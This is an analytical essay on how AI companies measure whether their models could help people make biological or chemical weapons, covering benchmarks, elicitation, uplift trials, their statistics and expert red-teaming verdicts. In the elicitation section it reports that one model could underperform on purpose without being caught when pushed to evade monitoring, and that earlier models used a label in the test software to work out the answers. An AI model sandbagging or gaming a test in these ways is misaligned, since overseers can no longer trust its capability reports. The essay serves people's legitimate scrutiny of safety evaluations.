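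Comparing successive models on the same test avoids some of this difficulty. OpenAI found Astra about level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on AAV prediction and on virus and host interaction, and somewhat better on the human protein (0.40 against 0.30). SecureBio, which tested Astra before its release, also found little overall change in knowledge. Astra had the highest score SecureBio had seen on the Virology Capabilities Test but scored lower than Sol on another test (61.6% against 67.6%). The gains were clearer in agent tasks. In rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, a helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance and Sol reached 69%.

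The models launched in November seem to have continued this gradual improvement. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 85.1% on a protein design benchmark, up from 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. The benchmark measures usefulness and has no risk threshold. SecureBio also saw no step change in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological skill. Comparing models from different companies is harder, because Anthropic lists no protein design score for GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and Ho and Berg noted in 2025 that outsiders rarely learn how one lab's model performs on another lab's private tests.

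### Why a low score means more than a high one

A model that can't find the mistake in a written protocol probably can't guide a beginner through a real one. A low score can therefore support a claim that the model can't give such help, provided the testers tried hard to get its best performance. A high score shows only that the model can do the tested part of the job. Ho and Berg similarly wrote that poor results are a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that good results are "highly ambiguous".

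Suppose, to use invented figures, that 95% of models able to give an attacker serious help would pass a certain test, as would 60% of models unable to do so. Someone who initially thinks a new model has a 50% chance of being dangerous should lower that estimate to about 11% if the model fails (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) ≈ 0.11), but raise it only to about 61% if the model passes (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61).

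Besides the dispute over tacit knowledge, Anthropic gave two reasons in February why it is hard to tell from strong test results how much a model would help a real attacker. It does not know how skilled the attacker would be, and its tests use safe stand-ins for the dangerous work. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* contrasts biology with hacking, where a model can act directly on its target. In biology, a person has to get materials and equipment and make the procedure work, so SecureBio expects risk to grow along a spectrum, with no single clear threshold.

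Automatic marking can also be inaccurate. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past screening by companies that make DNA to order. The marking program can pass designs that would not work biologically and reject approaches that might. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one target out of ten, but Anthropic doubts that differences between models on this test reflect differences in real-world success.

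A saturated test can no longer provide reassurance. In the invented example, suppose models improve until 95% of the harmless ones pass too. A pass then doesn't change the estimate, and hardly any model fails. Something similar happened with Anthropic's long virology tasks. In 2025, a score below 0.80 was part of the case for keeping Sonnet 4 under lighter protections. Anthropic's best models now score above 0.80, so these tasks can't support a claim that those models lack the ability.

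The Virology Capabilities Test stopped being useful for that purpose earlier, because even the weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 39.7%, well above the experts' average. Anthropic called the test saturated in 2025 because models had overtaken the experts, and it reported the later scores only to show the trend. Ho and Berg thought calling it saturated was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8% and models had plenty of room to improve. They were right that models could improve, as scores have since risen to almost 60%.

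Small differences on this test mean little, however. When Anthropic updated its version to suit newer models, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. The highest achievable score may also be well below 100%, because some questions are so specialised that experts may not agree on the answers.

### Getting the model's best performance

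Every claim that a model cannot do something depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get the model's best performance. OpenAI describes its scores as a lower bound because better prompts, further training or more time might raise them.

Outside reviewers criticized the budget Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 for the RNA task. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Those tokens cost about $50 at public prices. The human participants had two to three hours. The reviewers valued a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, or $300 to $750 for the task, and estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They wanted Anthropic to raise the budget, show how the score changes with it, or justify the limit.

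Money is a crude way to compare a person's effort with a model's, but the complaint is reasonable because models often do better on hard problems when they have more computing time. Anthropic's own results are consistent with this. In another version of the task, Anthropic allowed Mythos 5.1 two million tokens and 24 hours of tool use, and gave it eight earlier attempts with their scores. The model improved on every measure. The examples may have helped more than the larger budget, but the comparison can't separate their effects. Mythos 5.1 had already passed the 75th percentile with the smaller budget, so it remains unclear only whether a larger one would raise its average above the best human participant's score.

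Refusals can also lower a score. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra scored 63% if refusals count as wrong and 90% if they count as right, a difference of 16 questions out of 60. The threshold is 80%, so whether Astra crosses it depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. OpenAI counts them as right, which is the cautious choice but makes it hard to tell how much the models have improved. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the very large increases in Astra's reported scores to that. For the harder tests on novel weapons, OpenAI also reports results from a helpful-only version of Astra.

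A badly designed test can also produce a low score. OpenAI has retired a test in which the model was given five candidate proteins and had to identify those that would bind to a target. Exactly one was right each time, but the instructions did not include this. Astra scored 0.0% and Sol had scored 7.6%, while guessing with the knowledge that there was one right answer would score about 20%. OpenAI found that some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a label in the test software. The scores therefore depended partly on whether a model had found this clue, so Astra's zero is poor evidence that it lacks the biological skill.

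Any low score is weaker evidence of low skill if the model can underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

Mowshowitz expects someone to overcome current models' failures eventually, and he is not convinced that Anthropic's methods would detect this in advance. Repeating the tests with new tools after launch would help, but it could only reveal improvements that someone had already found.

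### How much the labs rely on benchmarks

In June 2025 Ho and Berg counted how many of each lab's published biological risk tests were benchmarks, by which they meant closed questions with automatic marking. Benchmarks made up four of ten tests (40%) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, two of four (50%) for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and four of five (80%) for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These numbers are so small that one extra test could have changed OpenAI's share by ten percentage points. The count also gives every test equal weight, regardless of how much it influenced the verdict. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have changed their tests since.

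Ho and Berg mainly criticized benchmarks for leaving out much of what makes the real work difficult. Written questions can't measure manual skill, and they barely address the problem of getting access to a suitable laboratory. But Ho and Berg had trouble judging the alternatives because AI labs published so little about them. For most of these other tests, readers could not tell what a result meant and had to trust the AI lab.

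They also saw good reasons to use benchmarks. Outsiders can read sample questions and compare scores over time and between companies, which they can't do with private exercises, and reusing an existing test is easier than inventing one. Anthropic uses automated scores to decide whether a new model is at least as capable as one that already has stronger safeguards. OpenAI chose its tests for known weapons because it thinks practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice. Both reasons hold even if a high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. In September Anthropic called its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for judging its most capable models.

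Ho and Berg concluded that the evidence available in 2025 did not show that a model could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon, but made it plausible enough that Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger protections to Opus 4. They thought answering the sceptics would probably require trials in which people do physical laboratory work with a model's help.

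## What do trials with human participants show?

An uplift trial tests people working with a model, whereas automated tests examine only the model. The organisers randomly assign participants to groups and give every group the same task. The control group has ordinary internet access, and another group also has the model, usually a helpful-only version. Specialists then grade the work without knowing which group it came from.

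Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group is much better at biology than the other, although chance can still make the groups uneven when each has only ten people. The control group shows what participants could do without the model. Graders who expect the model to help might mark its users generously, and blind grading guards against this.

In most trials, participants produce a written plan, which specialists can grade without anyone handling dangerous material. In the few trials where participants have worked in a laboratory, the models have helped much less.

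### Anthropic's planning trial

For its Claude 4 models, Anthropic asked participants to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, has described the set-up. Each group had 8 to 10 people, hired through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor, who had up to two days. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

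The control group averaged 25%. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 1.70 times. Those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, or 2.53 times, slightly below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times for stricter safeguards.

With a control score of 25%, an uplift of 2.8 times means a score of 70%, which is well within Opus 4's margin of 50% to 76%. Anthropic's table does not define the margin, but 70% falls within the 95% confidence interval on any of the usual readings. If ±13% is the 95% interval, the range is 50% to 76%. If it is a standard error, the interval is more than twice as wide. If it is the standard deviation of individual scores, the interval for the average of nine people is roughly 53% to 73%.

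The control score is uncertain too. Opus 4 would have reached the threshold if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%. In a group of ten, one participant scoring 25 points lower would have made that difference. The trial therefore can't distinguish a model slightly below the threshold from one slightly above it, and Anthropic was right to apply the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 anyway.

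A score of 63% also doesn't mean a 63% chance of success. Every participant with Opus 4 made critical failures, and a single error in an essential step would leave someone without a weapon even if they got most steps right. But a person who makes fewer mistakes has fewer to find and correct, and a real attacker would have more than two days to do it.

Anthropic reused these Opus 4 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so readers had no measurement of how much the newer model would help someone write such a plan.

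### Ratios and differences

Anthropic's threshold is a ratio, the score with the model divided by the score without it. No plan can score more than 100%, so a control score of 25% limits the uplift to 4 times. If the control group had averaged 36%, even perfect plans from everyone with the model would have fallen short of 2.8 times. Control groups may well improve as search engines add AI-written answers to their results. The measured uplift would then fall even if people with the model did as well as before.

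Uplift can also be measured by subtracting one score from the other, which gives a difference of 38 percentage points for Opus 4. The ratio and the difference can rank the same cases in opposite orders. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises beginners' chance of completing a task from 1% to 4%, and trained biologists' chance from 40% to 80%. The model quadruples the beginners' chance and doubles the biologists', so only the beginners' result would exceed a threshold of 2.8. But the model would add 30 successes among 1,000 beginners who tried the task, and 400 among 1,000 biologists.

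This also happens with real results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial in which novices answered biology questions and did coding tasks on a computer, with or without AI models. The table shows some of its results beside Anthropic's.

| Task | Without a model | With a model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons planning, Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 17 points | 1.7 |
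| Weapons planning, Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 38 points | 2.5 |
| Computer tasks, overall | about 5% | about 17% | about 12 points | about 3.5 |
| Computer tasks, DNA design | 17% | 78% | 61 points | 4.7 |
| Computer tasks, long virology questions | 58% | 53% | −5 points | 0.9 |

Measured by the ratio, the models helped more with the computer tasks overall than Opus 4 did with planning, but measured by the difference, they helped about a third as much.

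The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this headline figure is a third measure, an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and they rise faster than the chance of success, so accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the 4.16 as if it were a plain multiple of accuracy.

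The difference between the two scores is usually a better guide to danger than their ratio, because an extra successful attacker does the same harm however low the starting point was. Ratios are useful when a test is easier than the real task, because a doubling might carry over to real attacks, while a gain of 38 points couldn't if hardly anyone succeeds at them. Readers can calculate either measure if a lab publishes both raw scores, as Anthropic did.

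### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of practical work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates and about half from biological subjects. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The control group of 76 had only the internet, and the organisers blocked their access to AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

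Five tasks together stood in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff set the goals and taught safety but gave no instructions on method, and participants had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome, which the researchers registered before the work began, was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

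Participants with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone who had enrolled. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. Participants with models also finished that task about six days sooner, and more of them got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

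The figure of about 1.4 times that people quote from this trial comes from an analysis chosen after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome. Because so few participants completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the core sequence, the model estimates an uplift of 1.32 times, even though slightly fewer participants completed it with AI than without. This is because the estimate also uses results from tasks on which more people succeeded.

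The most plausible reading is that those models gave novices a modest benefit. The interval makes a very large benefit unlikely, though it doesn't exclude a doubling.

### Why good plans did not become good laboratory work

The computer trial had a different result, although both trials tested novices with models from about the same period. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Specialists write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Novices may also fail to get all the help a model could give. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded a picture to the model, although judging cells by eye was part of the work. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have removed the difference between the trials.

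Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to AI models came to think the models had helped them less, while participants without access became more confident that AI would have helped.

The results only partly support the idea that beginners fail because they lack manual skill. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells, which researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. Many more people failed at assembling DNA, where the AI models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Those are errors of information, which a better model might correct even if participants' manual skills stayed the same.

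Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can overcome the barrier, but it is little evidence of how often that happens. The skills he used to make an explosive also may not transfer to work with living organisms. The cell-growing result is better evidence for their view because it comes from dozens of ordinary people.

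### What "no significant difference" means

A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one that large. If a trial finds no significant difference, the model may have had no effect, or the trial may have been too small to detect one.

Suppose a trial about the size of Anthropic's has ten people in each group, and each person either succeeds or fails. If one person in the control group succeeds, six of the ten people with the model would have to succeed for the difference to be significant by the test that Hong and colleagues used (Fisher's exact test, one-sided, at the usual 5% level). Four successes would be a fourfold uplift but would not be significant.

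Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect that exists. If the true chances are 10% without the model and 40% with it, a trial of this size has a power of about 29%, so it would fail to detect this fourfold uplift about seven times in ten.

Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but far fewer people in both groups did. They later calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion (a rise from 6.6% to about 12% of participants) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the raw result is compatible both with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

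Two trials from 2024 provide little evidence about the models of 2026 because they tested much older ones. The research organisation RAND compared 15 teams planning biological attacks, some with AI models from the summer of 2023 and some without, and found no significant difference between the two groups. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild uplift, which was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

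Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how a small trial can lead to too strong a conclusion. The trial took place before the company released Beam, an open-weight model, in November. Twenty people without scientific backgrounds had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open model. A specialist graded the plans on 14 weighted points. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group 6.6, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero.

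Reflection called the result statistically insignificant, and then concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". No group worked without AI, so the trial did not measure uplift over the internet. That omission matters less than it might, because the typical participant scored zero, the lowest possible score, and so can't have gained anything on this marking scheme. A stronger objection concerns one Kimi user who scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. Reflection treated this person as an outlier who made the averages hard to interpret, but a threat assessment should account for exceptional people. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, and it would be important to know if even a few per cent of untrained people could get that far in an afternoon.

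### People who already have some training

Most of these trials tested beginners, because the lower thresholds in the labs' frameworks concern beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

Anthropic has run planning trials with experts. In 2025, biologists with PhDs who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a virology protocol task as those with the internet alone. In its 2026 model card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial with 33 participants in which experts scored 0.64 on average with AI and 0.37 without it. The difference was statistically significant, although even the best plans were not fully workable. The ratio between those scores is 1.7, the same as for novices using Claude Sonnet 4, but the experts'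 scores differed by 27 points and the novices' by 17. Experts start with higher scores, so they have less room to improve as a ratio, but they can still end up much closer to a working plan.

For the launch of ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI asked seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 and thought it could help people considerably, above all graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. They also found mistakes that could make a semi-experienced person lose months of work and thousands of dollars. The biological tests OpenAI listed for the launch included no trial with novices. The Future of Life Institute compared seven companies and found a human uplift trial only at Anthropic.

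Those are informed opinions about uplift, with no control group to check them against. The laboratory trial is a reason to be cautious about such opinions. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. In the trial itself, AI did not raise the completion rate.

### A proposal for common rules

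Each of these trials had its own kind of participant, task, marking scheme and standard for concern, so their results are hard to compare. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, propose that testers settle these choices before they collect any data. The team came from Amazon, which develops its own models, and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, which also helped to design Reflection's marking scheme. Their framework has three parts:

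1. It defines a non-expert. For biology, this is someone who has passed at least one relevant college course but has not completed a degree in the field.
2. It fixes the scope of the plan, which must cover several stages, from getting materials to using the weapon, and aim at 100 or more casualties.
3. It defines "material uplift". On at least one measure of plan quality, the gain must be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and amount to at least a tenth of the measure's scale.

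The framework also distinguishes two kinds of uplift. "Generative" uplift is the gain of participants who write a plan with the model from the start over those who have only the internet. "Revisionist" uplift comes from participants who first write a plan without the model, then improve it with the model's help the next day. A gain must pass on both comparisons to count as material. A final finding of uplift also requires expert-level instruction from the model and plans whose estimated chance of success reaches a threshold based on past plots.

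The team tested this on an unreleased model with 527 participants and 67 expert graders. Each plan received four to six blind ratings. In biology they found no material uplift, even though the graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of cases, above the framework's cut-off of 10%. The model met the criteria only for radiological weapons. Amazon then trained the model against the problems found and updated its filters, and in a follow-up test the model fell below the thresholds.

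With about 45 people in each group, this study improves on a trial with nine per group because it could detect differences less than half as large. Setting the criteria in advance also makes it harder for a company to explain away an awkward result.

The rule for material uplift is too demanding for a safety test, though. A model that greatly helped people write a plan from scratch, but didn't help them revise one, would pass as harmless, even though an attacker needs only one of the two. In at least one of the four weapon types, the two comparisons were both significant but pointed in opposite directions. Because the requirement of a tenth of the scale is based on absolute differences, it can also miss large relative increases. If the estimated chance of a mass-casualty attack rose from 1% to 10%, it would be ten times higher, but the difference of nine percentage points would fall short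 of the requirement. Such a model might meet the requirement on another measure, such as accuracy, but that isn't guaranteed.

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. That is often a sensible trade in a drug trial, but here a false alarm means some unnecessary filtering, while a missed effect could mean an unprotected model. It would be safer to check whether the top of the confidence interval falls below a dangerous level of uplift. A trial with very few participants could then never rule out dangerous uplift, because its interval would be too wide.

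### What the trials leave out

Participants had five hours in Reflection's planning trial and up to two days in Anthropic's trial of the Claude 4 models. Even the eight-week laboratory trial limited participants to four hours a day and forbade them to study at home. Under OpenAI's threat model for ChatGPT agent, an attacker would need to use the model over weeks or months. More time could increase the uplift, because people learn what to ask and can go back to the model each time something fails. It would also help the control group, so its overall effect on uplift is uncertain.

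Participants in these trials are usually paid volunteers who don't want to cause harm. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a page about an imagined attacker's life and motives, which may make the plans more realistic but can't reproduce years of obsession. In the laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. OpenAI's seven specialists thought the real threat would come from a resourceful novice who was willing to persist. Readers can learn little about such a person from an average over ordinary volunteers, or from a trial with ten people in each group, which may not include anyone like that.

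The trials also remove obstacles that a real attacker would face. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and a fully equipped laboratory, and they set the stages as separate tasks that participants never had to combine into a complete process. The planning trials involved no practical work. A participant's success therefore overstates how close a real attacker would be to a weapon. Removing these obstacles does not necessarily exaggerate the uplift, since a model might also help somebody find suppliers or set up a laboratory. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a report based on interviews with biosecurity specialists, notes that most tests concentrate on designing and producing a pathogen and that researchers understand the operational side less well.

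Most of the specialists who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. But all the trials of practical work published so far have used novices, so none directly measures how much a model helps a trained biologist in the laboratory. The expert planning trials are the closest substitute, but the laboratory result shows that a gain on written tasks can be a poor predictor of a gain in practical work, at least for beginners.

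The models in the trials are also old. Laboratory trials are slow and expensive. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, when Anthropic was already assessing Opus 4.6. The newest models their participants used, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived only in the last weeks of the trial. Transformer doubted that companies racing one another would take enough care to make laboratory trials informative. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for models more capable than Beam.

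## How does expert judgement settle the verdict?

No automated test settled whether Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for a model that can replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. On average, both models did better on the RNA design task than three quarters of the human participants, but Anthropic treats such a result only as an early sign of that ability. Most of the other evidence came from people who worked with the models and reported how much the models helped them.

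### What the experts did with Mythos 5

Before launching Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran four kinds of exercise with human participants, mostly using a helpful-only version of the model.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red teaming | Specialists in biological and chemical defence, some of them from Deloitte | Tested the model's help at every stage of developing a weapon | Help often close to that of a knowledgeable specialist |
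| Biological trial | Five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user | Planned a catastrophic scenario on paper | Moderate to high uplift by the teams' own account, but critical gaps in every plan |
| Chemical trial | Seven chemists with the model and three with only the internet | Worked alone on a plan involving a novel agent | Moderate uplift |
| Crop protection exercise | Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert | Spent 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease | Most generalists did better than the specialists |

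Anthropic mainly asked the red teamers whether the model could replace scarce expertise. They found it excellent at mastering the literature and combining knowledge from different fields. Several said that, within the limits of published knowledge, it gave design help that "few people could provide on demand". Anthropic did not publish the number of red teamers. In the chemical trial, Anthropic reported significant uplift over the three people without the model, but gave no scores for either group.

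Anthropic considered the crop exercise its strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might have crossed CB-2. Three of the six teams included specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and the other three had general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

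This exercise comes close to testing what CB-2 describes. It is demanding in one respect, because the specialists had the model too. If a generalist with Mythos 5 can match a specialist with Mythos 5, she can probably match one who works without it. But no team worked without the model, so the exercise didn't measure how far behind the generalists would have been without it.

The exercise also had only six teams. If generalists and specialists were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). The specialists could have had a modest advantage that a larger exercise would have revealed. A two-day plan to protect a crop leaves out most of what makes a weapons programme difficult.

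### Why Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the threshold

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near the CB-2 threshold but had not crossed it, and admitted that this was much less clear than its earlier verdicts. It thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team's work on a novel biological weapon and materially increase the team's chance of success. Anthropic therefore denied only that the model could replace scarce expertise across the whole process.

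The two weaknesses that most influenced the verdict were a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement. The model reliably recombined and extended published work, but it rarely proposed anything the reviewers considered new, and it tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work. The outside red team found that the model often identified scientific flaws in a request and carried it out anyway. It also produced optimistic plans that reviewers had to make it revise, and failed to account for how small errors add up over a long project.

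Anthropic also relied on two general observations. One is that AI models tend to do less well in real work than in well-defined tests, which is a fair reason for caution about high scores. The other is that getting their best scientific work takes expertise both in the science and in using AI. This is less reassuring, because the well-funded team of scientists that CB-2 describes could hire someone who is good at using AI.

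The two weaknesses raise a similar problem, because they matter only if the team can't make up for them. Participants needed their own expertise to separate the model's promising ideas from speculation, but a team of PhDs already has a lot of it. The model's poor judgement is mostly an inconvenience if a competent biologist can do the sorting, but if it takes one of the few world-leading specialists, the model hasn't replaced that specialist. Anthropic's published results don't clearly show which is true.

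Anthropic also listed as a limitation that it could not test whether the model's designs would work. The designs could be better or worse than the reviewers thought, so the lack of testing should make the verdict less certain but not more reassuring.

The verdict still seems right given the threshold's wording, which requires the model to replace the specialist from design to use. None of the five teams in the biological trial produced a plan without critical gaps.

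Despite the negative verdict, Anthropic added filters to Fable 5, the public version, that restrict advanced biological research. It acknowledged that a sophisticated state making a determined effort could still have a significant chance of getting the unprotected model, for instance by stealing the weights. The LessWrong post *do ai biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that companies already make many real decisions in this grey area below a threshold. It proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces the bottlenecks an attacker faces. Warning levels would fit Anthropic's actions in June better than a single yes-or-no verdict.

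### How the evidence changed with Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 Anthropic published the scales its expert red teamers used. The experts rate uplift from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare and crucial insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert), and the feasibility of a plan from 0 to 3. An uplift score of 4 is close in meaning to CB-2, and no expert has yet given any model that score.

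The biologists' median score for Mythos 5.1 was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower. The chemists disagreed with each other. Two of the three gave Mythos 5.1 a 3, meaning it is comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. Perhaps the third chemist asked harder questions, used the model badly or marked more strictly. With only three people, it's impossible to tell whose experience was typical.

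Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, though the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic saw only modest differences between the two models, so chance and the choice of participants seem more likely to explain the reversal than a change in the model.

The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists'. Anthropic and its partner, Frontier Design Group, concluded that generalists largely overcome the gap in expertise, while specialists keep a modest edge in spotting technical details, such as a trade-off between several resistance genes that the model had not flagged. But graders would also fail to tell the two apart if they were poor at recognising expert work, and the whole verdict relies on experts recognising when a model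 falls short of their own level.

Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to try designing a dangerous agent. The model contributed substantially, but the resulting plans were only marginally feasible. The fellows reported that it pushed back on weak ideas and helped them separate good options from bad ones. Their account is hard to reconcile with one of Anthropic's main reasons for the verdict, that the model extends any framing a user supplies without challenging it. Both could be true of different conversations, but Anthropic did not explain how it weighed the two.

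The list of weaknesses had also changed. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 often invented citations and data. By September, it found that Mythos 5.1 almost never invented citations but sometimes misrepresented the conclusions of real papers. Anthropic counted this among the disqualifying weaknesses. Another was poor technical calibration, as the model gave estimates without hedging and planned experiments that ignored stated limits on staff and laboratory space. Weak ideas and poor strategic judgement remained on the list.

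These are real faults, and subtle errors could do more damage to a project than obvious ones. But a careful reviewer can find faults in any model or human specialist. To show that a model can't replace a specialist, Anthropic needs to show that the model's errors are more frequent or more damaging than the specialist's would be. The published scores don't include that comparison for weapons work.

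Another reason for doubt is that the red teamers used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version than in the final one. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model, so it kept the verdict, but with modestly less confidence.

Three weeks later Anthropic used the same findings to place Claude Opus 5.5 below CB-2. It reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Reusing findings this way saves effort when two models are alike. But a series of modest differences can add up to a large one, so someone also has to compare each new model with the threshold.

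### The outside review of the Mythos 5.1 verdict

The outside reviewers who assessed the public evidence in September agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but they objected that the verdict depended too much on the opinions of a few people. They estimated that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the red teaming, three of them chemists, and urged Anthropic to recruit more.

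If a fifth of all qualified chemists would give the model a 4, a panel of three would include none of them about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and a panel of nine would still miss them 13% of the time. So "no expert has yet scored a model at that level" is fairly good evidence that such opinions are uncommon, but it doesn't rule out a substantial minority. That minority could be right, for example because its members know a field in which the model is unusually strong.

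The reviewers also worried that expert exercises are too slow. Models improve quickly, and a company may use a powerful model internally before the experts have finished. The reviewers wanted new automated tests aimed at the main obstacles to novel weapons, and criticized Anthropic for adding none since May. They thought current testing would probably be too shallow for more powerful models.

Their most serious complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risk. Frontier Design Group did help with the crop exercise, independent experts graded it, and Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA task. But Anthropic named nobody outside the company who had examined all the evidence and reached a separate conclusion about CB-2.

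For AI research ability, Anthropic did arrange something closer to this with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Mythos 5.1, including its visible reasoning. Anthropic also gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR worked without payment and drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR called its assessment preliminary and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, but readers still get a second opinion from people who saw more than the public did. Nothing comparable exists for the biology verdict. The reviewers suggested that an outside assessor should at least see the non-public data behind the verdict and be able to ask follow-up questions.

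### What experts notice and what they miss

Experts are useful because they can see why a model succeeds or fails. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of the long virology tasks, below the threshold of 0.80 that two earlier Claude models had passed. Anthropic looked at the answers, found that they were shorter and skipped small steps that earned marks, and concluded that the model's real ability had not declined. Somebody who saw only the score might have thought that it had.

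An automated test would also struggle to detect most of the faults that decided the CB-2 verdict. A model may do well on separate questions and still ruin a project because it keeps returning to the same design, or because it reassures its user about an obstacle and then reverses its answer when challenged. People notice these faults when they work with the model for hours and know enough to object. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others built on them.

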